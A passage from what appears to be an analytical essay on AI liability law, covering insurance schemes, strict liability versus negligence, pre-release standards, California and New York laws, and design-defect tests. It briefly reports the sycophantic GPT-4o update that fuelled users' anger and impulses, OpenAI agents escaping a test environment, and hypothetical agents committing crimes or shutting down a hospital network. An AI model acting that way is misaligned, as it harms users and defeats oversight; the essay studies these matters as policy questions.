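Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, proposed in 2024 that developers using more than a certain amount of computing power pay the government a fee for the risk posed by each training run. In return, the government would cover losses too large to insure. With the invented numbers above, the fee would be about $490 million. Because the fee is not a punishment, the limits on punitive damages would not apply. The developer would also owe it whether or not a smaller accident ever happened.

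Trout would set the fee by surveying independent experts and the developers. He would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, each person earns most by doing the same. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout admits that the method needs more testing, and honest experts can all be wrong. If the catastrophe destroyed the government, nobody would be compensated, and the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training.

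Weil wants legislatures to require private insurance before a company trains or deploys an advanced system. The company could proceed only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would help if the company's executives underrated the danger, because a more cautious insurer would also have to approve.

Private insurers may not be able to offer enough cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at a premium of 6 to 10% of the amount covered. He thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million.

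Trout also concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion judgment. Many startups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. The leading startups have grown a great deal since, though a $5 trillion loss would still ruin any of these companies. He doubts that another $20 billion at stake would much change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaves, because they believe they are racing to build a technology that will decide humanity's future. Competition pushes developers to fix faults that drive customers away, such as chatbots that invent facts, but it gives them much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt third parties.

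Trout therefore values insurers mainly for their potential influence over developers. He would require the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover for specific catastrophes, and would not let them insure themselves through subsidiaries. Ideally they would form a customer-owned insurer, called a mutual, which could employ specialists and pay for shared safety research. Trout thinks this arrangement would work better under strict liability than under negligence. Courts judge care partly by industry practice, so under negligence an insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to keep standards low. Strict liability gives it more reason to prevent accidents, because it pays for them regardless of the standard.

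Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers could tell which developers are safer, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage the developer from deploying models too widely or too fast.

Existing insurance covers little catastrophic harm. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Brokers expect these policies to pay for most AI losses so far, including those from invented facts and copyright claims. But Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks as their losses mount, while specialist insurers and startups try to fill the gaps.

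### Nuclear power's shared insurance

The United States dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when supporters of commercial nuclear power said it needed limits on liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. As of July 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds up to about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% could bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

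The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners take on all liability for damage to the public and must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law caps what they pay at the total insurance available, and Congress decides on any further compensation. No accident has yet used up the first $500 million of that insurance. Claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $71 million. But the Fukushima disaster in Japan has reportedly caused more than $90 billion in damage, and the cap for a comparable American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

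Supporters of the scheme say it pays victims reliably and quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it shields the industry from the full cost of a major accident. The cap also preserves the weak incentive that worries Weil, since an owner pays nothing extra once losses exceed it. Trout adds that the government based its own indemnity fees on each plant's maximum power output, so the fees gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

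AI developers would struggle to copy such a pool. Five of them would have to pledge $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that reactor owners raise together, and that sum would cover only 0.3% of a $5 trillion loss. The developers also train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous flaw in one company's model could well exist in the others.

### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a model would produce $20 billion in medical benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, and that the developer would earn $1 billion of the benefits. The release would be worthwhile for society. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care could release the model without paying for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, if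 it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $2 billion and would not release the model.

This is a serious problem for open releases, because the developer gives away much of the value, but a smaller one for a company that charges for access. Governments could also pay for valuable research directly, rather than leave strangers to bear the risk without compensation. The Future of Life Institute's bill limits the problem by applying only after a catastrophe, although fear of that liability could still stop a developer from releasing a useful model.

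Strict liability can also produce less care than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose the same developer, worth $100 billion, could spend $15 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Because the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the precaution reduces its expected payment under strict liability from $20 million to $10 million. That $10 million saving doesn't justify spending $15 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has met the standard of care and owes nothing, so it saves the full $20 million. That is enough to justify the precaution, and society avoids $500 million in expected harm.

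Negligence has this advantage only if a court would notice that the precaution was missing. If the developer expects the court to overlook this half the time, leaving out the precaution has an expected cost of $10 million, so the developer will again skip the $15 million precaution. Compulsory insurance could help under either rule if the insurer can see whether the developer took the precaution and lower the premium when it did.

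Another objection is that strict liability may make developers pay for other people's crimes. The Future of Life Institute's own examples of catastrophe include a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. The Institute's bill has no exception for misuse, though the developer could argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. Opponents can point out that makers of laboratory equipment do not pay for the harm from every poison a customer produces. Supporters can answer that the criminal will have no money to compensate the victims, and that the developer, unlike the victims, decided what the model learned and how well to guard it.

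A narrower statute could apply strict liability to what a model does on its own, and require proof of carelessness when someone deliberately uses it to cause harm. AI agents would make that line hard to draw, because a person might give an agent a vague instruction to make money and let it decide which crime to commit.

### How large the harm could be

The case for special rules depends on how likely catastrophes are. Weil reports that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that such laws could pass. Some evidence supports the doubt about risk. Each chatbot lawsuit concerns one death or a few, and Porcaro describes the data taken in the Hugging Face attack as fairly benign. Trout suggests that accidents caused by models inventing facts have stayed small because companies hesitate to use unreliable models for their most sensitive work.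 If he is right, the small losses so far are weak evidence about what will happen once models become reliable enough for that work.

Developers' own assessments are more worrying. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 claim that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. These classifications describe what a model can do or help someone do but don't estimate the likelihood or cost of a disaster, so a court could not use them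 to calculate Weil's punitive damages.

Even for conventional cyberattacks, estimates of losses differ widely. Trout lists one estimate of $30 billion in insured American losses from an attack that insurers expect once in 250 years, and another of $1.1 trillion in costs to the American economy over five years from a major attack. Part of the gap comes from what each one counts. Insurers absorbed about $3 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack without much trouble, but many property and cyber insurers suffered heavy losses in the COVID-19 pandemic from a risk they had not realised they were covering.

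AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government ask insurers to estimate the losses in imagined AI disasters, as the federal terrorism insurance programme does for bombings and cyberattacks. This could give legislators better estimates of how much a catastrophe would cost, though not necessarily of how likely it is.

If AI harms stay ordinary in size, the Future of Life Institute's bill would cost developers relatively little, because few accidents would meet its conditions. It also wouldn't help most people injured by AI, who would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. Weil's punitive damages would be a more expensive mistake, because courts could order developers to pay billions of dollars for catastrophes that were never likely.

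## The view that rules before release should replace or limit lawsuits

Negligence, product liability and strict liability all make a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. Some people would rely more on rules that a developer must satisfy before it releases a model, though for different reasons. One group thinks lawsuits are too weak to prevent the worst harm and wants regulation as well. Another thinks lawsuits are too expensive or unpredictable and would exempt a developer that follows the rules from some or all liability. Both approaches require someone who can write good rules for a frontier model.

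### Lawsuits as too weak

In 2024 Ramakrishnan favoured tort law over regulation. He still defended negligence law in 2026, but by then he thought that liability alone was inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that the country urgently needed rules that apply before harm occurs.

Ramakrishnan's main worry is that liability could discourage developers from investigating risks. Nobody yet understands some of the gravest risks well, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, and most of the people best placed to study them work for the developers. A developer that investigates such a risk may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability and negligence each make this problem worse in a different respect. Presumably, strict liability gives a developer more reason not to discover that its model has hurt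 someone, because that harm could be enough to make it liable, while negligence gives it more reason not to learn of a danger in advance, because ignoring a known danger is careless.

This is almost the reverse of Sharkey's argument that lawsuits force companies to produce information. Both effects could be real, since lawsuits can bring out existing documents and the fear of being sued may stop people from writing new ones.

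Cybersecurity provides some evidence for the second effect. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability and insurance will make AI safe, draw on how companies respond to data breaches. They and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often ran breach investigations to keep the findings from plaintiffs. Some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions.

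OpenAI was more open after the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The case is therefore little evidence of how a developer would handle a danger that nobody else had noticed.

Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of liability could make a developer more reckless between causing a disaster and losing the resulting lawsuit. In an invented example, a developer worth $100 billion expects to owe $120 billion, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. It could rush out a dangerous new model that has a 20% chance of earning $50 billion and an 80% chance of causing another disaster. The shareholders would keep $30 billion if the gamble succeeded and lose nothing more if it failed, because the first lawsuit would have bankrupted the company anyway.

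Legislatures could reduce these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer wrongfully hurts someone and either did not investigate or disclose the harm or did not employ independent evaluators. Directors who had not employed such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In 2025, he and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposed that developers should at least have to disclose their riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing and important internal deployments.

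### Lawsuits as too costly or unpredictable

The general argument that product liability costs too much predates AI chatbots. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made it in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), mainly about widely sold products. The makers of these products already lose customers when people hear about injuries, regulators set safety rules, and insurance covers many victims' medical bills. Lawsuits may therefore add little, while lawyers and courts cost roughly a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

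This reasoning applies best to a popular chatbot whose failures are in the news. It applies poorly when an escaped agent shuts down a hospital's network, because the hospital may not be a customer. It also relies on regulation that the United States does not have for frontier models. So it supports cutting back liability once a capable regulator exists, but much less so before then.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball begins by observing that many American innovations had limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. Software companies have had similar protection without a general statute, because their contracts disclaim liability and courts have no settled idea of what a careful programmer does. Ball thinks this protection is starting to weaken, and mentions litigation over a Snap filter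 that displayed users' speed and that plaintiffs blamed for terrible car crashes.

He is unsure that AI should keep software's protection from lawsuits for much longer, and he thinks defending the status quo is the riskiest option for the industry, because judges could impose strict liability without any legislature voting for it. He suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. This might be an agency like the FDA or a private body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Alternatively, the industry or a standards body could write best practices, and a company that met them would in effect be safe from lawsuits. A startup with a different approach could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

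Ball also sketches a more unusual system for businesses that use AI agents. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for each use, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital. Participating developers would be protected from tort claims. A reader commented that this misses the central question of what a careless developer owes to people it has no contract with. Ball does say the contracts could compensate bystanders, but the developer and the customer would both save money by promising bystanders less, so a legislature would have to set a minimum.

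Ball mostly agrees with those who think lawsuits are too weak to prevent catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses, so liability gives them only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes. He would consider narrow technical standards for catastrophic risks, or shared insurance like the nuclear industry's.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) is more concerned with unpredictability. Judges without technical expertise could shape the industry by accident, and fifty states could write conflicting rules. Under a Rhode Island bill, for instance, a developer would be liable to people who had not used its model if the model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it. The court would presume that the model had whatever state of mind the claim required. Large developers can hire lawyers to handle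 conflicting state rules more easily than small ones can. The commentary also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety, though that seems at least as likely under regulation as under liability.

### What a safety standard needs

Ball's compromises depend on a standard that developers can meet and courts can trust. A conventional product standard has a list of hazards, a measurable limit for each, a test that different laboratories can repeat, and a certificate that applies to a fixed design.

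*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains how rules before release work in established industries. The manufacturer identifies the ways its product could hurt people and rates each by severity and likelihood. It reduces unacceptable risks first by changing the design, then by adding guards, and finally by informing users. The required tests can be very precise. For example, the European Commission's rules for evaluating HIV tests specify how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to measure and what score is good enough.

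It is hard to write a pre-release standard for a general-purpose model because the model's hazards depend on what people use it for. A standard can still list the most serious known hazards, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, so an incomplete list limits the standard but doesn't make it useless.

Agreeing on the limit is harder. Engineers can count how often a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, but they cannot look up what rate is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi found that European standard-setters were reluctant to set thresholds for harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil-society groups agreed that elected bodies should make such decisions. A legislature could set a limit for chatbots too, but it would have to defend a rule that tolerates some deaths.

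Testing is also difficult because engineers can't divide a trained model into parts, check each part, and then check that the parts work together, as they can with an engine or an ordinary program. Pouget and Zuhdi compare a trained model to the human body. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI in safety-critical software because of this difficulty. A laboratory can repeat a test on a model by sampling many answers, but the results may not carry over to real conversations.

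The certificate is probably the weakest part, because developers and deployers keep changing a model after its release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days after finding that it had made the model much more sycophantic. A certificate for the earlier version would have been useless to people using the new one. Regulators could limit retesting to large changes, but they would need a way to tell in advance which changes were large.

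A certificate issued before release would also come too late to prevent some harms. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that the usual approach to product safety assumes a product is dangerous only after release. A faulty brake line does not threaten the public until the car is on the road, but an AI system may escape its test environment. OpenAI's agents did so three years later, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. Certification would require similar tests, so rules would have to cover how developers run them as well as the results.

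### Europe's delay and the FDA's partial answer

The EU has tried to build a system of this kind. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk uses, such as in medical devices and education, and relies on two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details. Following an adopted standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

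The standards were immature when Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in 2024. The Commission's research body had examined eight promising ones and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the new standards. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

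The delay is good evidence that precise standards take longer to write than legislators expected. It is weaker evidence that nobody can write them, because the EU delayed partly to simplify its rules for business. But the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, and standards for those should be easier to write than standards for a general-purpose model.

Even finished standards would give European developers limited protection from lawsuits. The presumption of conformity applies to the AI Act, not to compensation claims. Under the EU's new product liability directive, obeying a mandatory safety rule is a complete defence only if the rule itself caused the defect.

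The FDA has a partial answer to the problem of products that keep changing. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. For example, the maker of a program that finds signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it still catches at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans.

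This works because the program has one job and doctors broadly agree on what it means to miss a stroke. A frontier developer could write a similar plan for one kind of behaviour, such as how its chatbot responds when users talk about suicide, but it could not list every ability that the next round of training might add. The FDA's flexibility also rarely comes with immunity, because most AI devices reach the market through clearance instead of full approval, and *Riegel* does not protect makers of cleared devices from most claims.

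Sharkey proposes instead that regulators learn from lawsuits before they adopt formal rules. This avoids locking a bad standard into law, but people have to get hurt first, so it makes more sense for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes.

### What compliance is worth in court

The *Restatement (Third)* already sets out American courts' general approach to safety rules. A product that breaks a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. Complying with the rule counts in the maker's favour but does not settle the case, because the rule may be out of date or may only set a minimum.

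Some states give compliance more weight. Texas law presumes that a maker is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the government. The United States has no such standard for frontier models.

California considered giving developers much stronger protection. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given a developer civil immunity if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model. A victim could then have lost even if she proved the developer had been careless. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This would have changed less,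 because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It might mainly have made it harder for her to use the accident itself as evidence of carelessness.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

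Courts would probably do something close to this anyway, since an independent audit already bears on whether a company was careful. But if the auditor found a serious weakness and the developer ignored it, the report would be some of the plaintiff's best evidence.

The final text also narrowed what an auditor examines. Under a late draft, the auditor would have assessed whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Under the law as signed, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A good audit may therefore help show that the company was careful, but it gives a court much less help in deciding whether the model's design is defective.

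BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill two weeks before it became law. It objected that nobody had specified how the state would "identify" a standard that matters in court. It also predicted that companies would feel pressure to buy supposedly voluntary audits as a defence against lawsuits, and wanted the bill to stop plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit as independent proof of fault. The law rules out liability based "solely" on failure to meet one of its standards, but a plaintiff could still argue that skipping an audit was one of several careless decisions. Supporters of the law would be unlikely to see this pressure as a flaw if it leads developers to get useful audits.

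A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California must be registered from January 2029. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They must report the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years, which could help plaintiffs whose injuries emerge slowly. Newsom has ordered the state to speed up work on both laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives deadlines of May 2027 for the criteria for verification organisations and December 2027 for key work on the register.

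Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not let the industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under the two laws, a developer can still decline an audit, and if it agrees to one, it can choose and pay the auditor. The payment must not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants more work still has a reason to be lenient.

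On 18 November 2026 Newsom published an expert panel's proposals for a much stricter system. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The panel wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR, which tests models for developers, had told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

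These are recommendations for legislation. If California made such standards mandatory, breaking one would become strong evidence against a developer. Testing during training could also catch some dangers that arise before release. The legislature would still have to decide whether meeting the standards should protect a developer in court, and the history of SB 813 suggests it would be reluctant to grant full immunity.

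New York's RAISE Act mainly requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The bill that AI Frontiers described in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the state, not victims, will enforce it. As in California, a victim who sues for negligence could still use the developer's published protocol as evidence.

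The federal approach relies more on the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary and unenforceable White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the federal preference for self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills California passed at about the same time. The accord does not change anyone's tort liability, though a company that signed it and then did not hire an auditor would have to explain that to a jury.

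### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws and the lawsuits through pre-emption, under which a valid federal law displaces state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself. In November 2026 Newsom still complained that the federal government left regulation to the companies.

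The effect of pre-emption would depend on what it covered. If Congress blocked state regulation but left tort law alone, lawsuits would become more important, since little else would control developers. AI Frontiers favours federal action to prevent fifty state regimes, and acknowledges that without clear federal rules, cases like *Garcia* will probably decide how the country handles AI harms. If Congress also blocked lawsuits and put nothing in their place, victims would have to pay for their own injuries and developers would face little legal pressure to prevent them.

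Congress has restricted lawsuits on better terms before. In the 1980s, claims over childhood vaccines were driving manufacturers out of the market. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund, now financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The FDA reviews each vaccine before anyone can sell it, and an official table lists the injuries presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear within a certain time. A similar arrangement for frontier models would need a regulator that could judge them before release, a fund large enough to compensate the people they injure, and an agreed list of the injuries they cause. Officials can use decades of medical records to write that list for a vaccine, but they would have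 much less evidence about a model that changes every few months and does thousands of different jobs.

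## Can a model found by trial and error have a defective design?

AI has no compensation fund like the one for vaccines, so someone who is injured by a released model and sues under product liability usually has to prove that the model was defective. Everyone who uses the same version gets the same weights, so her claim will usually be about the design. But developers do not design the weights, which Ramakrishnan calls "discovered rather than designed", and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) raises the question of how anyone could prove that billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers are defective.

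Mark Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars think such proof will ordinarily be infeasible, and that under mainstream theory this is a reason for strict liability. He thinks the theory biases the analysis towards strict liability. Abraham and Sharkey think courts can judge a design without knowing how the model arrived at its output. A court would still need to know which parts of a model count as its design.

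### What people choose and what the search finds

The training algorithm adjusts each weight by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the model's error rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.3. The algorithm does this for all the weights, over and over, until the error stops falling much. No engineer decides that the weight should be 0.3, and she couldn't tell from the number alone what the weight does.

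People choose what surrounds this search, including the data, the reward, the system prompt and safeguards such as a filter that blocks some answers. They then see how the model behaves, and if they dislike the result, they change the data, the reward or the instructions and try again.

The developer's choices look much more like design than the weights do. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt is plausibly part of a model's design, so a plaintiff could object to a prompt that told the model to put great weight on pleasing the user. The reward seems similar, because the developer picks it from several possibilities and it affects every copy of the model. But a plaintiff who objects to the reward has to show that a different one would have produced a safer model, and nobody can be sure of that until someone trains a model with it.

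### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good example because the company explained what it had changed and what went wrong. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since the previous May. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model.

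The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

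OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The updated model still validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Release was part of the trial-and-error process. OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April, then monitored its use for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

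OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, and planned to try some later models on volunteers first. Carmakers also learn from accidents, but they can't replace every airbag in a day. Models are easier to repair, so it is tempting to release one and see what happens. Users that weekend had little chance to be careful, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and so had not proactively announced it.

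### Manufacturing and warning defects

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, which seems impossible when every copy of a model is identical. There could be exceptions, such as a server that loads a corrupted file or the wrong version. A plaintiff might also point out that identical weights can give two people different answers, because developers usually have a model choose its words partly at random. She could compare a rare dangerous answer to one cracked bottle in a large batch, but a fault in the bottling line cracked the bottle, whereas the model produced the answer by its normal process. Ramakrishnan thinks it is probably inappropriate to treat egregious flaws in a model's behaviour as manufacturing defects.

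Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University and a reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, thinks the *Restatement (Third)* could lead courts to hold AI developers strictly liable whenever their safety measures fail. As he reads it, manufacturing defects and malfunctions are both departures from what the maker evidently intended. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical conditions, so an airbag that does exactly that has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. AI developers typically state their safety aims as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer would then depart from the developer's intention, and the developer would be strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

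Suppose a chatbot without a filter gives 100 users harmful answers, and a filter would stop 90 of them. A developer that adds the filter is strictly liable to the other ten users. If the filter is cheap, leaving it out is a design defect that makes the developer liable to the 90 users it would have protected, so adding it is still the better choice. But if the filter is so expensive or experimental that no court would require it, a developer without it may owe nothing, while a developer that installs it owes ten people compensation. The tax would therefore mostly discourage safety measures that go beyond what the law requires, which may be the ones most worth encouraging for a new technology.

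Geistfeld proposes returning to what he regards as the original meaning of section 402A. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to eliminate all risk, so a single harmful answer would not necessarily be a malfunction.

This would remove the tax, but it gives warnings a lot of weight. A developer could tell users that its chatbot may give dangerous advice, then argue that they expected some. The new European directive does not allow a warning to make a defective product safe. The remedy also works poorly for people like Suzanne Adams, who never used the chatbot her son was talking to and had no expectations of it.

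Courts may have a simpler option. Carmakers want their cars not to crash, but a crash is not automatically a manufacturing defect. A court could likewise treat "filter harmful content" as a goal and look for the specification in the filter's actual rule, such as blocking any answer it scores above 0.9 for danger. If a harmful answer scored 0.8 and got through, the problem would then be with the design. This approach is harder to apply to behaviour that comes from training, because the goal may be the only description anyone has written. If a court treated the Model Spec as OpenAI's specification, every sycophantic answer that weekend would have departed from it.

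A warning claim does not depend on how the model came to behave as it did. OpenAI has since said that its release notes had too little information about the update, and promised to explain known limitations in future. But a warning helps only if the developer knows or should know about the danger and the user can act on it. A user whose chatbot agrees that he is being followed is unlikely to remember a warning in the release notes.

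### Working through the risk-utility test

Most serious claims will therefore depend on whether a safer design was worth its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice about mixing medicines. Extra training would prevent 15 injuries, valued at $10 million each, and would cost $110 million in computing, staff time and lost usefulness. The benefit would be

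15 × $10 million = $150 million

The training would save $40 million more than it cost, so the original design is defective.

But suppose the extra training also makes the chatbot reluctant to discuss symptoms. Six people whom it would have sent to hospital stay at home, and they suffer injuries of the same value. The net benefit is now

(15 − 6) × $10 million = $90 million

This is less than $110 million, so the original design is not defective. The 15 people it injured lose their cases, although the training would have protected all of them.

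The result changes at four side injuries. The design is defective if the training would have caused three, for a net benefit of $120 million, but not if it would have caused five, for a net benefit of $100 million. A verdict could depend on this difference of two hypothetical injuries, because the developer never did the training. In the airbag example, engineers could fit the gentler inflator and repeat the crash test. With a model, the developer would have to retrain it and then look for new problems in everything else it does. The GPT-4o update shows how hard those problems are to predict, since its parts had looked good separately.

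If nobody can estimate the side injuries, the burden of proof may decide the case. Ramakrishnan reproduces California's standard jury instruction, under which the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The instruction lists the disadvantages of an alternative design among the factors to consider. If the jury can't tell whether there would have been three side injuries or five, the developer loses in California, but the plaintiff loses in a state where she must prove a reasonable alternative design.

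Retraining can also fail. If only half of attempts succeed, a developer should expect to pay for two, or $220 million, to save $150 million. By the time of the trial, somebody may have found a version that works, and the cost will then look like $110 million, the cost of a single attempt. A court that judges the design as of the time of sale should use $220 million, but jurors who have seen the successful version may find that difficult.

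### What can count as the safer alternative

An earlier version of the same model is the best alternative design when the two versions are similar. In the GPT-4o case, millions of people had already used the earlier version, and OpenAI went back to it.

Suppose that a man in a manic episode tells the April version that he plans to stop his medication and drive across the country. It encourages him, and he crashes. His lawyer could run the conversation through both versions many times. If the April version encourages him in 60 of 1,000 runs and the earlier one in 4, the share of these answers due to the update is roughly

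(60 − 4) ÷ 60 ≈ 93%

This is good evidence that the update caused the encouragement, though he would also have to show that the encouragement caused the crash. If the earlier version encourages him in 40 of 1,000 runs, the share drops to a third, and he would probably lose on causation even though the April version is measurably worse. The comparison is also somewhat artificial. He might have written different messages after a different first reply, so replaying his actual messages tests a conversation that might never have happened.

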